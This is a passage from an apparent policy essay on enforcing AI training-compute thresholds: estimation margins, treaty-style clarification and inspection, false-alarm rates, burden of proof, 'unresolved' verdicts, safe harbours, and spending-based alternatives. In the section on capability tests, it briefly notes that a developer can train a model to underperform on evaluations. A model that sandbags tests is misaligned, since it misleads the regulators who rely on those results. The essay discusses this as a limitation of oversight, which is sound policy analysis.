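The limit of 10^25 is inside that range. If the errors follow a bell curve and 95% of them fall within the margin, the chance that the true total is over the limit is about 23%. Any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 / 1.3) and 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 / 0.7) has a margin of error that includes the limit. The guidelines apply the limit to the estimate itself, so a developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 doesn't have to notify the Commission, while one that reports 1.1 × 10^25 does, even if its true total is below the limit.

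The margin covers uncertainty in the estimate and doesn't allow extra training. A developer that learns during the run that its total will be 1.05 × 10^25 is over the limit and must notify the Commission, even if its first estimate was within 30% of that figure. A developer could abuse the margin by calculating 0.9 × 10^25 with one formula and 1.1 × 10^25 with the other, then reporting only the lower figure. The guidelines call for the provider's best judgement, so the developer should record both results and explain its choice. Recalculating the total from measured values after training would settle many of these cases.

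### A question before an accusation

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out a procedure for resolving doubts about a country's compliance. Countries should first try to resolve a doubt by exchanging information. A country that receives a request for clarification has 10 days to answer and must explain how its answer resolves the matter. If the answer is inadequate, the treaty's Executive Council can ask for further clarification and have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the country that raised it can ask for a special session of all member countries.

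A compute regulator could begin in the same way, by naming the jobs it thinks are connected and asking the developer which model they belong to. This takes little effort and would clear up most innocent cases. In the US cash-deposit cases, by contrast, agents usually seized the money before they interviewed the owner. Because asking warns a dishonest developer, the regulator should first tell the cloud companies to preserve their own copies of the records.

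The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country with as little as 12 hours' notice. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither country involved can vote. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the request was abusive and considers whether the requesting country should pay some of the costs. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these safeguards are untested.

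A compute treaty would need similar protection, because a government could demand inspections to delay a rival's training or to learn about its data centres. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, so a suspected country can't block one with the help of a few allies.

### The Kara Sea earthquake

An incident in 1997 shows what can happen when officials voice a suspicion before experts have checked it. On 16 August, sensors recorded a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. A year earlier, Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests. According to NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), the first analysis suggested that the event could have been on land and that its signals resembled an explosion's. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts told senior officials it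 was a nuclear explosion. Russia denied this and demanded an apology.

Seismologists had better information within days. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, explain that the event was under the Kara Sea, in water about 400 metres deep, where a nuclear test was not credible without a vast drilling operation. The nearest station in the treaty's monitoring network was out of service that day. But a station in Finland, outside the network, recorded a pattern of waves typical of earthquakes, and a small aftershock followed about four hours later.

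US officials were still calling the event unresolved in late September. The CIA ruled out a nuclear explosion only on 4 November, after a panel of experts reviewed the evidence (Arms Control Today, *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*, 1997). The panel still wouldn't say whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

The suspicion had some basis, since the panel also concluded that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August. A developer could face a similarly unlucky coincidence if a chip failed in the week it changed cloud companies. The best evidence came from outside the official network, so a compute regulator should consult electricity suppliers and cloud companies before making a suspicion public. The panel could clear Russia of a nuclear test without identifying the cause of the tremor, and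 a regulator who establishes that a model's total compute is below the limit can likewise close the case without learning why the run stopped.

### Inspecting without taking secrets

If the developer's answer doesn't settle the matter, the next step is to check its records. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must be as unintrusive as their task allows. The inspected country can protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty and propose alternatives to full access.

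Baker and colleagues describe how a compute inspection could become more intrusive in stages. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then take more samples from the facility or team. If that failed, automated tests that normally give only a yes or no could reveal more detail. The developer's own employees, who already know many of its secrets, could then be the first people to look at its declarations directly. Inspectors would read the code only as a late resort.

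A developer may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that a developer who refuses is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the rules could make refusal itself an offence. Making refusal a separate offence is fairer, because the regulator can punish it without claiming to know what the developer was hiding.

### Setting the error rate in advance

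Nuclear safeguards checks have a false-alarm rate built into their design. Inspectors calculate how much nuclear material a plant should contain from its opening stock, deliveries and shipments, and compare that amount with what they find. Measurements are never exact, so there is nearly always a difference. The system raises an alarm only when the difference is more than k times the standard deviation of the measurement error, with k usually between 2 and 3.

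The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that in 1977 an advisory group proposed numerical goals to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), including one for the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

The same method would work for comparing a developer's declared compute with an independent estimate. Suppose the gap between the two figures for honest developers follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 10%.

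| Alarm if the estimate exceeds the declaration by | Honest developers flagged | Developers caught if the true total is 20% higher | Developers caught if it is 30% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (k = 2) | 2.3% | 50% | 84% |
| 30% (k = 3) | 0.13% | 16% | 50% |

The stricter test flags far fewer honest developers but misses many more false declarations. A standard deviation of 10% may also be too low, since honest estimates from the two EU formulas can differ by a factor of two. With errors that large, this test would detect only very large omissions.

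Baker and colleagues write that the IAEA can respond to ambiguous findings by taking a plant's physical inventory again, although this is slow and costly. The equivalent for compute would be to recount the job records.

### Who has to prove what

A final decision needs a higher standard than an alarm, and the standard should depend on what happens next. Let p be the probability that the developer is structuring, F the harm of acting against an honest developer, and M the harm of failing to act against a dishonest one. Acting does less harm on average when

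p × M > (1 − p) × F, and so p > F / (F + M)

A letter asking about two jobs does little harm. If F is one-nineteenth of M, the regulator should send the letter whenever p is above 5%, so the 9% chance of structuring after a flag in the earlier example is enough. If a wrongful fine is nine times as bad as a missed offender, p must be above 90% to justify a fine. The 34% probability from the two suspicious findings together would therefore justify a demand for documents but not a fine.

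The values of F and M are political choices, and a regulator should publish its standard before it has a case to decide, because a developer can't prepare a defence against a standard it hasn't seen. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

The AI Act puts part of the burden of proof on the provider, which must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, if it disputes the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. Before rejecting the evidence, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for its decision.

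This presumption is about what a model can do, so rebutting it wouldn't answer an accusation of structuring. But a compute rule could use a similar presumption when totaling a model's compute. If records show that one job started from another's checkpoint, the regulator could presume that both belong to one model unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer has the records and can easily produce them. The regulator should still have to prove that the developer meant to evade the rule, because an honest developer with poor records may be unable to show that it didn't.

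Developers also need a way to appeal. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Competitors may overtake the model before then. A proposal in Lawfare for an industry-run regulator of frontier developers would allow appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The cost of appealing matters as much as the number of stages, since hardly any owners in the cash-deposit cases pursued their dispute with the government until a judge decided it.

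### A third verdict

Verdict hardware that reports only pass or fail has no good way to report that information is missing. A chip may have broken before it sent its last receipts, or the developer may have started from weights with no certified history. Counting missing information as a fail will incriminate honest developers, but counting it as a pass gives dishonest developers a reason to discard their records.

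A third verdict, "unresolved", would start an inquiry without implying guilt. It would reduce secrecy very little, because a choice among three verdicts reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two.

Delay is dangerous because a developer with 10,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP while keeping a case open for 60 days. The EU removes much of the incentive to stall by keeping a provider's duties in force until the Commission accepts its argument that its model doesn't pose systemic risks. An unresolved case about a model's compute total could work the same way, with the developer meeting the duties of an over-limit model until it produces the missing records.

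That isn't enough when a rule bans large training runs altogether, because the run could finish before the inquiry does. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases a verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during an investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for 60 days would cost about $29 million. Saving a checkpoint and stopping only the disputed run would be much cheaper, because the chips could do other declared work.

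Regulators can also abuse an unresolved verdict. An open case may frighten off customers and investors, and a regulator with weak evidence may leave it open rather than admit a mistake. An unresolved verdict should therefore expire on a fixed date. If the developer has withheld records, the regulator can then decide on the evidence it has and penalise the refusal separately. If the records were lost by accident, the regulator should drop the accusation but include a cautious estimate of the missing compute in the model's total.

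Some developers may repeatedly receive unresolved verdicts. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a developer from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. These penalties could also punish an honest company whose unusual chips cause the same discrepancy every month. A fairer way to distinguish honest companies from evasive ones would be to require better logs after the second unresolved verdict and consider penalties only if the company doesn't keep them.

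### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them from a particular accusation. Under compute rules, a regulator could presume that a developer did not intend to evade the rules if it kept certain records from the start. The compute would still count toward the limit. The closest existing proposal, from Erben and colleagues, is the voluntary submission of cloud records.

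| Practice | What the developer would log or declare | How a developer could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from checkpoints | One run number for all the jobs, each job's starting checkpoint and the cause of each stop | Registering one run as two |
| Repeated fine-tuning | A running total that includes the base model, with a report each time it grows by a set amount | Starting again from zero under a new model name |
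| Multi-site training | A responsible coordinator, all the sites and their dates, and the expected total | Leaving out a site |
| Reuse and distillation | All the parent models, and the compute used to generate private data | Concealing an unreleased teacher |

The safe harbour for resumed runs would be the least risky to offer. Once all the jobs have the same run number, stopping more often can't lower the run's compute total, and the cloud company has its own record of many of the faults. The regulator can detect a single run registered as two by checking whether the second started from random weights.

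Fine-tuning is harder to check when several companies are involved. A developer could pass a model to a company that appears independent, which would start its own compute total. The safe harbour should require both companies to declare any payments or contracts between them. For multi-site training, the regulator can compare the coordinator's list with what the participating sites report, though this check will miss any site that appears on no list.

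The safe harbour for distillation would be the weakest, because no one can tell from a list of parent models whether it is complete. It should protect developers only for the models they have named.

A safe harbour also shows dishonest developers how to look honest. The regulator should audit some qualifying developers at random and withdraw the protection from any that made a deliberately false declaration. Failure to qualify shouldn't count as evidence of structuring, or small laboratories would come under suspicion just for having fewer administrative staff.

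### The case against the threshold

Some critics would avoid much of this work by replacing the threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a compute rule raises too many difficult technical questions, such as whether to count compute twice when a run restarts from an earlier checkpoint. American states might answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another. Developers would have reason to stay just under the limit, and regulators would respond with audits that burden companies without making anyone safer.

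Ball made a related point in 2024 in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. If cloud companies have to identify only customers above a published compute threshold, evaders can learn from it how small each piece of a run must be.

Critics also argue that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) links the appeal of thresholds to a period when larger pre-training runs improved models fairly predictably. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. On a difficult science test, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%, although o1's extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering,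 which doesn't count as training. Google has an interest in this argument because it is subject to compute thresholds. But Anthropic's statement that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP supports the argument, at least against California's threshold.

Defenders reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure danger precisely. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models to examine more closely, and they point out that the Commission can designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. They would have a permanent expert body adjust the threshold as technology changes. Epoch AI agrees that compute has advantages, including that it can be compared between companies.

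Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would fail if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them greatly with little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. The further training of Cursor's Composer took a lot of compute, which a cumulative threshold would count, so Composer isn't an example.

### What could replace it

Capability tests more directly measure what regulators care about. But Erben and colleagues point out that results depend on how the tester words the questions, and that a developer can train a model to underperform. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so these tests can't enforce a limit on training itself. They too could lead to false accusations if an inspector mistook a poor score for deliberate underperformance.

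A threshold based on training cost is more like a compute threshold than it seems. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million. The price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold for lower prices as well as better algorithms. They would also have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments.

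Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large developers. In their sample text, a rule would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. How a company divided a training run would then not matter, because all the spending would count.

Companies could still divide the spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. They are probably right about the largest companies. If a group of smaller firms shared staff and chips, a regulator would again have to ask whether the arrangement had a business purpose.

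The larger weakness of a spending rule is that a company could train a model well above the EU threshold without being covered, since a billion dollars is more than 140 times the estimated $7 million cost of a training run at that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the frontier. A spending rule also couldn't enforce a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size.

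Another option is a combined rule, which would cover a developer only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and spent more than a set amount each year. California's SB 53 already works somewhat like this, but uses revenue instead of spending. A combined rule would spare small developers, for whom a false accusation is hardest to bear. However, a regulator would still have to work out which of a large developer's jobs belonged to the same model.
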